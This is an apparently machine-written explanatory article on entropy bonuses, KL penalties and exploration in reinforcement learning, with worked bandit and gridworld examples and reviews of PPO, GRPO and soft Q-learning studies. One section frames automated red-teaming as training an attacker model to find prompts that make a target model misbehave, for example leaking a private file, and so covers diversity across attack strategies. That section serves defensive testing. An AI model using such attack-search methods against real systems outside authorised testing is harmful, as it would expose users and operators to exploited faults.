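# Entropy regularisation in reinforcement learning for safety: how it aids exploration and how it fails

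## Exploration, exploitation and the entropy bonus

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by acting and receiving a score. Entropy regularisation adds a term to the training objective that rewards the system for keeping its choices random. Reinforcement learning systems tend to settle on the first behaviour that scores well, and the added term is meant to keep them varying their behaviour so that they find a better one. Researchers first applied the technique to abstract search problems, and later to video games and simulated robots. Some now apply it to language models, including models trained to attack other models and expose their faults before someone malicious does.

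The underlying problem is the exploration–exploitation dilemma. The textbook example is the multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several levers whose payouts the player does not know. If lever A always pays 1, B always pays 0.9 and C pays nothing, a player who tries C, then B, and stays with B will earn 0.9 a turn and never learn what A pays. Exploitation means pulling the best lever known so far. Exploration means pulling another lever to learn what it pays, which lowers the player's earnings whenever that lever turns out worse. With three levers and fixed payouts, the player can solve the problem by trying each lever once. The problem gets hard when payouts are noisy, when there are billions of levers, or when a payout comes only after a long series of right moves.

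### Policies, advantages, PPO and GRPO

The learner chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, that gives each available action a probability in each state, or situation. After each action, the environment gives the learner a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from that moment on, often with later ones discounted. The bandit has one state and ends after one pull, so its reward and return are the same.

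Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented REINFORCE, a basic family of algorithms for improving such a policy. The learner samples an action, observes the reward r, and shifts the network's parameters to raise the log-probability of that action in proportion to r − b, where b is a baseline. Williams proved that the average step is in a direction that increases expected reward, for any baseline that does not depend on the action just sampled. Methods of this kind are called policy gradient methods.

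An individual learner can depart from this average. With b = 0, every pull of B makes B more likely, because 0.9 is positive, and a run of early Bs can leave the policy hardly ever sampling A again. Williams described the simplest case, a learner with two actions whose expected movement is always towards the better one. It still ends up choosing one action for good, and with some probability that action is the worse one. Williams compared this to a random walk that drifts towards one absorbing barrier but can end at the other.

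A baseline between 0.9 and 1 would fix this problem in the bandit, because pulling B would then lower B's probability. Modern methods use an estimate of the policy's average return as the baseline, so r − b becomes the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the average. But if the policy nearly always pulls B, its average return is close to 0.9. B's advantage is then close to zero, and A's advantage of about 0.1 affects the update only on the rare turns when the policy pulls A.

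A policy-gradient step is reliable only near the policy that produced the samples, so a large step can ruin a policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to address this, and it became a standard algorithm. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and clips this objective so that it stops increasing once the ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. With a limit of 20%, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this limit averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further but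 does not limit the ratio itself, as the tutorial *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out.

PPO needs a second network to estimate the baseline, and for a language model that network is typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the need for this network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores them all. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one output in a group of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the successful output gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. According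 to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than other methods; DeepSeekMath used 64. It is also why researchers worry about entropy collapse, in which randomness falls so far that the samples are nearly alike.

### Red-teaming as a search for many answers

Automated red-teaming uses a model to search for inputs that make a target model misbehave, so that the target's developers can fix the faults. It fits the reinforcement-learning framework closely. The attacker, usually a language model, is the policy. Its action is a prompt, which it writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The target responds, and a judge determines whether it misbehaved. The judge may be another model or a mechanical check, such as whether an agent sent a file it should have kept private. In the simplest version,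 the reward is 1 if the target misbehaves and 0 otherwise, so the attacker's expected reward is its attack success rate, the share of attempts on which the target misbehaves.

Suppose the three levers are attack strategies and their payouts are success rates. A strategy here is the way an attack works on its target, as distinct from its wording. A gambler who has found A can ignore B, but a developer still needs to know about B, because it is a separate fault that lets nine in ten attempts succeed, and a defence against A may not fix it. An attacker trained only for success rate drifts towards A, so a million successful prompts from it are evidence of only one fault. The developer also can't tell from those prompts whether the target resists B or the attacker stopped trying it.

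One solution is to repair A, then train the attacker again so that it can find B. But each round takes a whole training run, and an attacker that has narrowed down to A rarely samples B at the start of the next round.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse, in which a policy converges on one or a few kinds of output although others would also earn reward, to the goal of maximising expected return. If this is right, better optimisation would not stop the narrowing. A regulariser only opposes the pressure, and its strength needs careful tuning. The bandit example makes the paper's claim plausible, because even if A and B both gave a reward of exactly 1, any mixture of the two would have the same expected reward, and nothing in the objective would favour keeping both.

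### Entropy and the policy it favours

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The sum is over all actions, and using the natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. A policy that always pulls B has an entropy of zero. A policy that pulls the three levers with equal probability has an entropy of log 3, about 1.10 nats, which is the maximum for three actions. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 give 0.36 nats. The entropy bonus adds β × H to the expected reward, where β is the entropy coefficient, so each nat of entropy counts as much as β units of reward.

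With language models, one must specify what the entropy is measured over. Taricco (2026), in the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the entropy of single actions, whole trajectories, visited states, tokens and complete responses, and warns that high token entropy need not mean useful exploration. For example, if each attack prompt belongs to exactly one strategy, the entropy of the prompts equals the entropy of the strategies plus the average entropy of the wordings within a strategy. An attacker with one strategy and a thousand equally likely wordings has a prompt entropy of 6.9 nats. An attacker with three equally likely strategies and ten equally likely wordings for each has only 3.4 nats, although a tester would much rather have the three strategies.

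The policy that maximises expected reward plus the bonus has a simple form. The quantity to maximise is Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) log p(a), on condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to that condition, the usual device for maximising under a constraint, and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

r(a) − β(log p(a) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log p(a) gives r(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every action. Hence

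p(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(r/β) over all actions. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) treats the same bandit problem and arrives at the same kind of policy. The maximum is unique, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves in a more general setting; physicists know the result as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

For the three levers and β = 0.1, the exponentials are exp(10), exp(9) and exp(0), or about 22,026, 8,103 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. Other values of β give very different policies:

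| β | A (pays 1) | B (pays 0.9) | C (pays 0) | Expected reward | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

The relative probability of two options depends only on the gap between their rewards divided by β. B's reward is 0.1 below A's, so A is exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as B at β = 0.1, and exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely at β = 0.01. Options within roughly β of the best are therefore chosen regularly, while those far below it are almost never chosen. This can appeal to red-teamers, because β = 0.1 keeps B in use but not the useless C. The drawback is that the policy keeps pulling worse levers indefinitely, losing about 0.03 of reward per turn at β = 0.1 and 0.20 at β = 1.

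*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a regularised optimum of this form gives every action some probability, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few actions. The proof is correct, but the probability can be too small to matter in practice. C's share of 0.00003 is above zero, yet a policy with that share pulls C about once in thirty thousand turns. B's share at β = 0.01 is also above zero, but an attacker with those odds would in practice have one strategy.

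### How hard the bonus pushes

The optimum is where training would end with unlimited time and exact gradients. How fast a policy moves towards it is a separate matter. A network typically produces a score z(a) for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p(a) is exp(z(a)) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Raising z(a) slightly raises p(a) at the rate p(a)(1 − p(a)) and lowers every other p(b) at the rate p(a)p(b). The entropy in turn changes with each probability at the rate −(log p + 1). Multiplying the rates and adding over all actions gives

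∂H/∂z(a) = −p(a)(log p(a) + 1) + p(a) Σ p(b)(log p(b) + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H. The two terms in p(a) alone cancel, which leaves

∂H/∂z(a) = −p(a)(log p(a) + H)

The quantity −log p(a) measures how surprising an action is, and H is the average surprise. So the bonus raises the score of every action more surprising than average and lowers the score of the rest. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, H = 0.36 and the scores change by about −0.227, +0.185 and +0.042, before multiplying by β. Most of the increase goes to the second most likely action. The least likely action, usually the one the policy has tried least, gets less than a quarter as much.

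The push from the entropy bonus weakens as an action becomes very rare because it is multiplied by p(a). The logarithm grows in magnitude, but far too slowly to offset the shrinking p(a). When the most likely action has probability 0.9, the push on an action with probability one in a million is about 0.000013, roughly three thousand times weaker than on an action with probability 0.01.

The reward gradient is also small for rare actions, because the derivative of expected reward with respect to z(a) is p(a) times the advantage, and so has the same factor p(a). With only levers A and B, β = 0.1 and exact gradient steps of size 1, A needs about 130 steps to reach a probability of one half if it starts at 0.01, and about 360,000 if it starts at one in a million. Without the bonus, it needs about 540 and 5 million steps. The bonus therefore helps, and proportionally more for the rarer action,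 but that action still needs hundreds of thousands of steps. A real learner does worse, since it must estimate the reward part of the gradient from samples, and a policy that pulls A once in a million turns has no samples of A. The bonus is thus better at keeping actions from becoming rare than at making rare ones likely again. Directed exploration, which favours what the learner knows least about, tries to address this weakness.

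### Bonus, maximum-entropy return and KL penalty

Strictly, an entropy bonus is a term in the loss, the function that training minimises. The term encourages random action choices at each state the policy visits, without accounting for how those choices affect entropy at later states. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning includes future entropy in the return, so the policy also learns to reach states where it can stay random. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) calls this distinction crucial, because only the maximum-entropy objective maximises the entropy of whole trajectories.

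A forked corridor illustrates the difference between adding an entropy bonus to the loss and including entropy in the return. The left branch leads to a room with one exit, the right branch leads to a room with four, and every exit gives a reward of 1. With a bonus in the loss, the policy goes left half the time, because both branches give the same reward and an even split maximises entropy at the fork. It takes each of the four routes on the right one time in eight. With a maximum-entropy return and no discounting, the right branch is worth an extra β log 4 because the policy still has four exits to choose from. The exponential formula then makes right four times as likely as left, so each of the five routes has a probability of 0.2.

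A KL penalty is a cost for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. The cost is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Expanding the logarithm shows that the negative of the divergence equals the entropy of π plus the average of log π_ref under π. A KL penalty therefore contains an entropy bonus, together with a pull towards whatever the reference finds likely. If the reference is uniform, that pull is the same for all actions and only the entropy bonus remains; in the setting with future states, as *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) notes, the penalty then turns into maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

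With a non-uniform reference policy, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus can behave very differently. The same Lagrangian derivation, given in full in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), yields an optimum proportional to π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β), which is the reference policy reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference pulls B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each. With β = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum pulls A less than 3% of the time, compared with 73% under an entropy bonus of the same strength. A KL penalty protects the original model's variety, but an attack strategy that the original model almost never wrote stays rare unless its reward is well above the rest.

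PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO, as DeepSeekMath defined it, puts the penalty directly into the loss. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04. In either place, the penalty can fail to protect diversity if its coefficient is small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, which is the normal case. As the coefficient β shrinks, any advantage in success rate comes to outweigh closeness to the original model, and the policies with the highest success rates tend to repeat a few safe outputs. The paper predicts that training under a weak KL penalty will drift towards such policies and lose diversity.

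### Where the bonus came from

The entropy bonus goes back to Ronald Williams and Jing Peng. Their *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (1991) used variants of REINFORCE to look for the optima of several mathematical test functions. One variant, which included a strategy of maximising entropy, did especially well on the more hierarchically organised tasks. The following year, Williams explained that the algorithms tended to converge to local optima, points where every small change makes things worse although a better solution lies further off. The entropy term was one of several modifications meant to counter this. Williams claimed only that it helped certain network architectures on tasks where the search benefited from some hierarchy.

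Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to deep networks. Their algorithm, A3C, trains many copies of an agent in parallel. They added β times the gradient of the entropy to the ordinary policy gradient, so their bonus is part of the loss. They credited Williams and Peng and reported that the term improved exploration by "discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". They set β to 0.01 for Atari games and a car-racing simulator, and to 0.0001 for continuous motor control, where the policy chooses from a range of numbers instead of a list of actions. The paper includes no comparison of runs with and without the bonus, so a reader cannot tell how much of A3C's success it explains. They also did not explain why randomness in the policy should help a gradient method avoid getting stuck at a poor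 solution. A later explanation is that entropy smooths the objective the method is optimising.

A year later Schulman and colleagues listed the bonus as an optional part of PPO, "to ensure sufficient exploration", and cited both earlier works. They left it out of their comparison on the seven robot tasks, and PPO with clipping still did well.

The Atari results do not support a word as strong as "ensure". On Space Invaders, where points come quickly, the best version of A3C scored 23,846, against 9,063 for the best of five earlier agents that had no entropy bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must go a long way before earning any reward, the three versions of A3C scored between 41 and 67 points, and the five earlier agents between 13 and 84. A3C therefore had no clear lead on the game that most needed exploration, though the scores do not isolate the bonus's effect because the agents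 differed in many other ways.

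## A gridworld where the bonus frees stuck policies

The usual argument for an entropy bonus is that a random policy visits more states, and so finds rewards that a settled policy would miss. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, built an experiment in which the bonus helped for a different reason. They argued that a bonus can help a policy-gradient method only by making the gradient estimates less noisy or by changing the shape of the objective. Their experiment had no noise, so by their argument the bonus must have helped by changing the objective.

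### Exact gradients on a 5×5 grid

The environment is a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions. Going all the way right leads to a reward, and going all the way down leads to a better one. The policy is a softmax with a separate score for each action in each square, so it has 100 parameters.

The researchers knew the rules of the grid, so they could calculate the gradient exactly by summing over all squares and actions instead of estimating it from sampled runs. They trained the policy from many random starting points, and about 25% ended in a suboptimal policy, one that earned no more than going straight to the worse reward. None did when the researchers also rewarded entropy and let the coefficient β decay during training. Each step's entropy counted towards the return, so this was strictly maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rather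 than an entropy bonus in the loss.

The calculation always included the better corner's reward, so a failure to visit that corner can't explain the 25%, though it could for an agent that learns from samples. More visits would have given the learner no new information, so the bonus must have worked by reshaping the objective. The exact gradient still weights each square by how likely the policy is to reach it, so a more random policy gives the better corner more influence on the update.

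### How a policy with full information gets stuck

A simplified version of the grid shows what goes wrong. Suppose a run lasts four moves, each of them right or down, and the policy goes right with the same probability q in every square. Four moves right earn 0.9, four moves down earn 1, and any mixture earns nothing. The expected reward is

0.9q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴

This is 0.9 at q = 1 and 1 at q = 0, but only 0.12 at q = 0.5, so bad policies lie between the two good ones. A policy that starts above q = 0.51 moves to q = 1 and stays there. One move down loses the 0.9, while the better reward needs four moves down in a row, so a small shift towards going down always loses more than it gains.

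The entropy bonus adds β times the entropy of each move to the objective. At β = 0.1 the policy is still stuck, at a q of about 0.9999. At β = 0.35 the worse peak has disappeared, and the objective rises steadily as q falls from 1 to a single maximum at q = 0.14. A policy there earns only about 0.54, because it still goes right too often. Gradually lowering β to zero then moves the maximum to q = 0, where the policy earns the full 1. The worse peak comes back once β falls below about 0.33, but by then the policy is on the better peak's side of the valley.

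So the coefficient has to start high enough to remove the worse peak, and then fall so that randomness doesn't keep reducing the policy's reward. Ahmed and colleagues likened a decaying coefficient to methods that first optimise a heavily smoothed version of a problem and then gradually make it harder.

### Probing the landscape with random perturbations

The real grid has 100 parameters, so nobody can plot its objective directly. The researchers probed it with random perturbations instead. They took the parameters θ of a trained policy, picked a random direction d, and evaluated the objective O a small distance α away on either side, at θ + αd and θ − αd. If Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the two changes in the objective, then close to θ

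Δ₊ − Δ₋ = 2α ∇O·d

Δ₊ + Δ₋ = α² dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The difference therefore measures the slope in direction d, and the sum measures the curvature. If both changes are negative in every direction, θ is at a local maximum. If both are close to zero, the region is flat.

No sampled direction around the worse solution improved the true objective. The slope was negligible and the curvature slightly negative, so the policy sat on an almost flat top. When the entropy term was added, many directions led upwards. The true objective also dipped into a sharp valley along the straight line from the worse solution to the better one. Adding entropy replaced the valley with a smooth path, which in some cases rose all the way.

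The second result is weaker than the first. To draw the smooth path, the researchers also gave every action a minimum probability, so the path reflects both the entropy term and a more random policy. A straight line between two peaks can also mislead, because it may cross a valley that a curved route would avoid. Random directions become less informative as a model grows. In a test on a simple function with 10,000 parameters, the method missed the upward directions when there were few of them, although noisy gradients usually missed them too.

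### What changes when the gradient comes from samples

*Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) examines the bonus's effect on the objective separately from its effect on sampled gradients, using one small problem for each.

In the first example, a car starts in one dip of a valley and should cross a ridge to reach a deeper one. The policy has two parameters, the strength of its steering towards the target and the spread of its random actions. The return has two peaks, at 71.8 and 62.2. Rewarding random actions with β = 0.01 or 0.1 did not remove the lower peak. At β = 0.5 only one peak remained, but the policy there had a return of just 64.1. A bonus for visiting varied positions, with a weight of 0.1, also left a single peak but reduced the return much less, to 71.7. Bolland and colleagues suggested changing the weights during training,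 and called entropy bonuses heuristics that nobody should rely on exclusively.

The paper's second problem is a corridor of 15 tiles with a reward only at the far end. The policy has one parameter, the probability of going right. Its return already has a single peak, so it doesn't need smoothing. But the learner estimates the gradient from eight runs of 100 steps, and if none of them reaches the end, the estimate is zero. A policy that mostly goes left therefore appears to have no room for improvement. An entropy bonus pushes it towards going right half the time, whether or not any run has found the reward, so the learner's update is more likely to improve the policy.

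In both the grid and the corridor, becoming more random moves the policy towards the better option. The gridworld result supports using a decaying bonus to protect against early commitment when the better option is within reach of random variation. In the simplified grid, a policy that goes right or down with equal probability makes four moves down in one run out of 16. If the corner were 20 moves away, it would get there in about one run in a million. This difficulty doesn't appear with exact gradients because they include even the rarest events.

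### Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah

Ahmed and colleagues then looked for the same smoothing in three simulated robots: Hopper, which has one leg, Walker, which has two, and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner. All three run in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Their actions are continuous, so the policy draws each action from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with a mean that depends on the state and a standard deviation σ. The entropy of such a distribution is

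log σ + ½ log(2πe)

for each dimension of the action, and depends only on σ. The researchers could therefore set the entropy by fixing σ, without adding a bonus. They trained with REINFORCE and scored each finished policy with its randomness switched off.

In Hopper and Walker, policies with σ above 0.1 learned faster than those with σ = 0.1, and their final reward was two to eight times as high. The best learning rate was ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. In Hopper, the curvature of the objective fluctuated widely during training when σ was low, and much less when it was high. A constant learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest curvature, so steadier curvature allows larger steps. At one poor Hopper solution, 84% of the sampled directions curved downwards when the policy had no randomness. At σ = 1 almost none did, and the objective rose steadily along a path to a much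 better solution.

HalfCheetah behaved differently. Policies with more randomness learned somewhat faster, but all reached a similar final reward, and the random seed mattered more than σ. Raising σ barely changed the curvature, and the researchers found no rising paths from poor solutions to good ones. They therefore called the effect of entropy environment-specific, and noted that testing only Hopper and Walker would have led them to different conclusions. The difference surprised them because the tasks have such similar mechanics.

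This half of the paper gives weaker evidence for smoothing than the grid does. The gradients again came from samples, so a higher σ also changed which states the robot visited. The researchers used large batches to limit the noise, but they trained only five seeds per setting, which they acknowledged were too few for fine comparisons. They also held σ fixed, so they did not test whether a bonus would have kept it high.

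More recent theory explains part of the link between spread and step size. The log-probability of an action a under a Gaussian with mean μ is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²), plus terms that do not depend on μ. Its slope with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², typically about 1/σ in size because a − μ is about as large as σ. Its second derivative is −1/σ². Shrinking σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes the slope about ten times steeper and the curvature a hundred times larger. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the PPO objective scales in the same way, under assumptions that mainly require certain averages to stay finite. As the policy narrows, a learning rate that was safe early in training can become too large.

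### Whether PPO needs a bonus in simulated robots

Although randomness helps this much on Hopper and Walker, the largest study of whether PPO benefits from an entropy bonus on these tasks found that it mostly does not. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks to compare over 50 design choices, including entropy bonuses and constraints that kept entropy above a threshold. None of these bonuses or constraints helped significantly except on HalfCheetah, where the entropy constraint helped most, though the choice of threshold hardly mattered. The researchers suspected that the benefit came from the strong penalty at the start of training, before the algorithm adjusted it, which would make the constraint resemble a decaying bonus.

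They conjectured that a careful choice of the initial policy had made the bonus redundant. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and performance was very sensitive to their initial standard deviation. A value of 0.5 worked best on every task except Hopper, where a higher value did better. Making the initial actions almost independent of what the robot observed improved performance on Humanoid, the most complex of the five robots, by 66%. If the conjecture is right, a policy that starts with a suitable spread of actions already has enough randomness to learn from, so a bonus adds little. The scoring may also have put the bonus at a disadvantage, because each agent's score was its average over one or two million steps, which favours fast learners over those that explore longer and finish higher.

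More initial randomness is not always better. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) reports that legged robots trained with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, learned faster and more stably with an initial standard deviation of 0.15 than with 1. The smaller value keeps the first actions close to the robot's default posture, while the larger one spreads them almost evenly over the permitted range.

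Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, searched for PPO's best entropy coefficient on four MuJoCo tasks, after dividing each continuous action into a list of discrete ones. Their results differ from both earlier studies:

| Task | REINFORCE with a higher fixed σ | PPO with an entropy bonus or constraint | Best β for PPO with discrete actions |
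|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Faster, better final policy | No significant help | Not tested |
| Walker | Faster, better final policy | No significant help | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | Faster, similar final policy | Helped | 0 |
| Ant | Not tested | No significant help | 0.01 |
| Humanoid | Not tested | No significant help | 0.0001 |

In the large PPO study, an entropy bonus helped only on HalfCheetah, which is also the only task where Choe and Kim got their best results without one. So whether entropy helps depends on the algorithm, the initial policy and the form of the actions as well as the task, and a coefficient that works in one setup is at most a starting point for another. Counting future entropy in the return brought only modest gains on these four tasks.

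Part of the trouble may be that the standard bonus measures the randomness of the sampled actions rather than the executed ones. A Gaussian policy can sample actions beyond the limits of a robot's actuators, so the software clips or squashes each action before the robot executes it. PPO usually measures entropy before that step. The derivative of the Gaussian's entropy is 0 with respect to the mean and 1 with respect to log σ, however large σ is. The bonus therefore keeps pushing log σ up at a constant rate, even when most samples already land near the limits and a larger σ no longer makes the executed actions more varied.

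*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences in a simulated walker with 80 muscles. With the standard bonus at β = 0.001, 71% of muscle commands were within 5% of a limit, compared with 30% without a bonus. Measuring entropy after the squashing step, with the same coefficient, reduced the share to 19%. The corrected bonus also pulls the mean away from the limits, because a policy that sits at a limit varies little in the commands it executes.

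## One untried action, and why randomness is a slow search

In the gridworld, the exact gradient already included the better corner's reward, so the learner never had to find it. A learner that knows only about what it has tried faces a harder problem, and randomness helps it much less. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) reduces this problem to a bandit that a sensible learner solves with one try but that can take an entropy-regularised learner thousands.

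### A bandit with one unknown action

Their Problem 1 has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 either always gives +2 or always gives −2. Each of the other N − 2 actions gives slightly less than 1 (0.999 in the experiments). The learner is given all of this except the sign of action 2's reward, and its prior assigns equal probability to both signs.

The learner can find out action 2's reward by trying it once. If the reward is 2, the learner can keep choosing action 2 and get 1 more per episode than from action 1. If the reward is −2, the learner has lost 3 compared with action 1 and never needs to choose action 2 again. Over L episodes, the expected gain from trying action 2 is L/2 and the expected loss is 3/2, so it is worth trying whenever there are more than three episodes.

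Soft Q-learning, a maximum-entropy method, estimates the value of each action and chooses with probability proportional to exp(value/β), the same rule as for the entropy bonus. Its estimate for action 2 is the average of +2 and −2, which is 0, and the estimate stays there until the learner tries the action. With N = 100, the chance of trying it in any one episode is

1 / (1 + exp(1/β) + 98 exp(0.999/β))

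At β = 1 the denominator is about 270, so the learner takes about 270 episodes on average to first try action 2. At β = 0.2 it takes about 14,600, and at β = 0.1 about 2.2 million. A learner that chose uniformly at random would take 100. No value of β improves on that, because action 2 has the lowest estimate, and any weight on the estimates makes the learner less likely to choose it.

The rule uses only the average payout, so an action that might pay 2 gets the same probability as one that certainly pays 0. At β = 0.2, about 99% of the choices go to the 98 actions the learner already knows are worse than action 1. The policy is almost as random as possible, with an entropy of 4.60 nats out of a maximum of 4.61 for 100 actions, but it still rarely chooses the only action worth trying.

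O'Donoghue and colleagues used the example to criticise "RL as inference", a popular interpretation of maximum-entropy methods in which exp(value/β) stands for the probability that an action is optimal. In Problem 1, the true probability is one half each for actions 1 and 2 and zero for the rest. Soft Q-learning at β = 0.2 assigns 0.01 to action 1, 0.00007 to action 2 and 0.99 to the rest combined.

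### Thompson sampling and K-learning

Random variation of this kind is undirected exploration, often called dithering, because it does not depend on what the learner has yet to find out. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a directed method. Before each episode, the learner draws one possible version of the world at random, according to how likely it considers each version, and takes the actions that would be best in that version. In Problem 1, the version where action 2 gives a reward of +2 has a one-half chance of being drawn, so the learner has a one-half chance of trying action 2 in the first episode. On average, it first tries action 2 in the second episode, however many other actions there are. Thompson sampling never picks any of the 98 slightly worse actions, because they are not best in any possible version.

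K-learning keeps the exponential rule but replaces each action's average payout with a value that also rises with uncertainty. For action 2 that value is

β log(½ exp(2/β) + ½ exp(−2/β))

At β = 0.2 this is 1.86, close to the best possible payout of 2, and the chance of trying action 2 rises from 1 in 14,600 to 43%. K-learning also sets β itself, by minimising an upper bound on the reward the learner can expect from the best action. For N = 100 this gives β ≈ 0.13 and a 92% chance of trying action 2 in the first episode. After that try no uncertainty remains, so β drops to zero and the learner always picks the best action.

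Regret measures the cost of a learning method as the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. The Bayes-optimal policy, which minimises expected regret given the learner's starting beliefs, tries action 2 at once. It loses nothing if the action is good and 3 if it is bad, or 1.5 on average. Thompson sampling loses 1 on average while it waits to discover a good action and 3 on a bad one, which averages 2. O'Donoghue and colleagues report at most 2.2 for K-learning. The formula above gives the figures for soft Q-learning:

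| Method, with N = 100 | Chance of trying action 2 per episode | Average episodes to first try | Average regret up to then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| K-learning | 0.92 | 1.1 | At most 2.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform choice | 0.01 | 100 | 51 |
| Soft Q-learning, β = 1 | 0.004 | 270 | 136 |
| Soft Q-learning, β = 0.2 | 0.00007 | 14,600 | 7,300 |

Soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to N even at its best setting, where β is so large that it chooses actions uniformly at random. At smaller β, regret still grows in proportion to N, and the wait before the algorithm tries the untried action also grows exponentially in 1/β.

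A simple fix would be to start action 2's estimate at 2 instead of 0. Even a learner with no randomness would then try that action immediately. This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, another form of directed exploration. It requires the learner to track which actions it is uncertain about, and an entropy term doesn't contain that information.

### DeepSea, where reward needs a long run of correct moves

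In Problem 1 a single action reveals the answer. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues designed a test called DeepSea in which finding the answer takes a long sequence of actions (*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, 2017). The learner starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid. Each move takes it down one row and one column to the left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. Reaching and opening the chest takes N right moves in a row, so a single left move rules it out for that episode. The action that moves the learner right varies from cell to cell, so the learner can't succeed by repeating one action.

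A learner that moves at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)^N, and so needs 2^N episodes on average. Each extra row requires one more correct move, which halves the chance and doubles the wait. The wait is about a thousand episodes at depth 10 and 1.1 × 10^15 at depth 50. (The paper puts the last figure at over a quintillion, which is about a thousand times too high.)

An entropy bonus can't shorten this wait, because a policy that goes left or right with equal probability already has the maximum entropy. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) proved this in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* for a similar chain of states with no penalty for moving. Until the learner first reaches the reward, its estimates are all zero, so the exponential rule gives every action the same probability whatever β is, and the first success on a chain of S states takes at least 2^(S−1)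 − 1 episodes on average. In DeepSea, the small penalty for moving right makes the estimates favour left, so entropy-regularised choice does slightly worse than tossing a coin.

An optimistic learner assumes that the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise. It goes right wherever it knows how to, and at the first unfamiliar cell on the diagonal it tries one of the actions. Either result shows which action moves right, so it learns at least one more cell per episode and opens the chest within N episodes. Thompson sampling assumes treasure in about half its episodes, so it needs about 2N. At depth 50, that is 50 or 100 episodes instead of 10^15.

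A learner that seeks out unknown actions can still fail if it looks only one move ahead. Once it knows what both actions do in the first cell, going right from there again brings a small penalty and teaches it nothing immediately, so it stops going right and never opens the chest. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for search that also takes into account what an action will make it possible to learn later.

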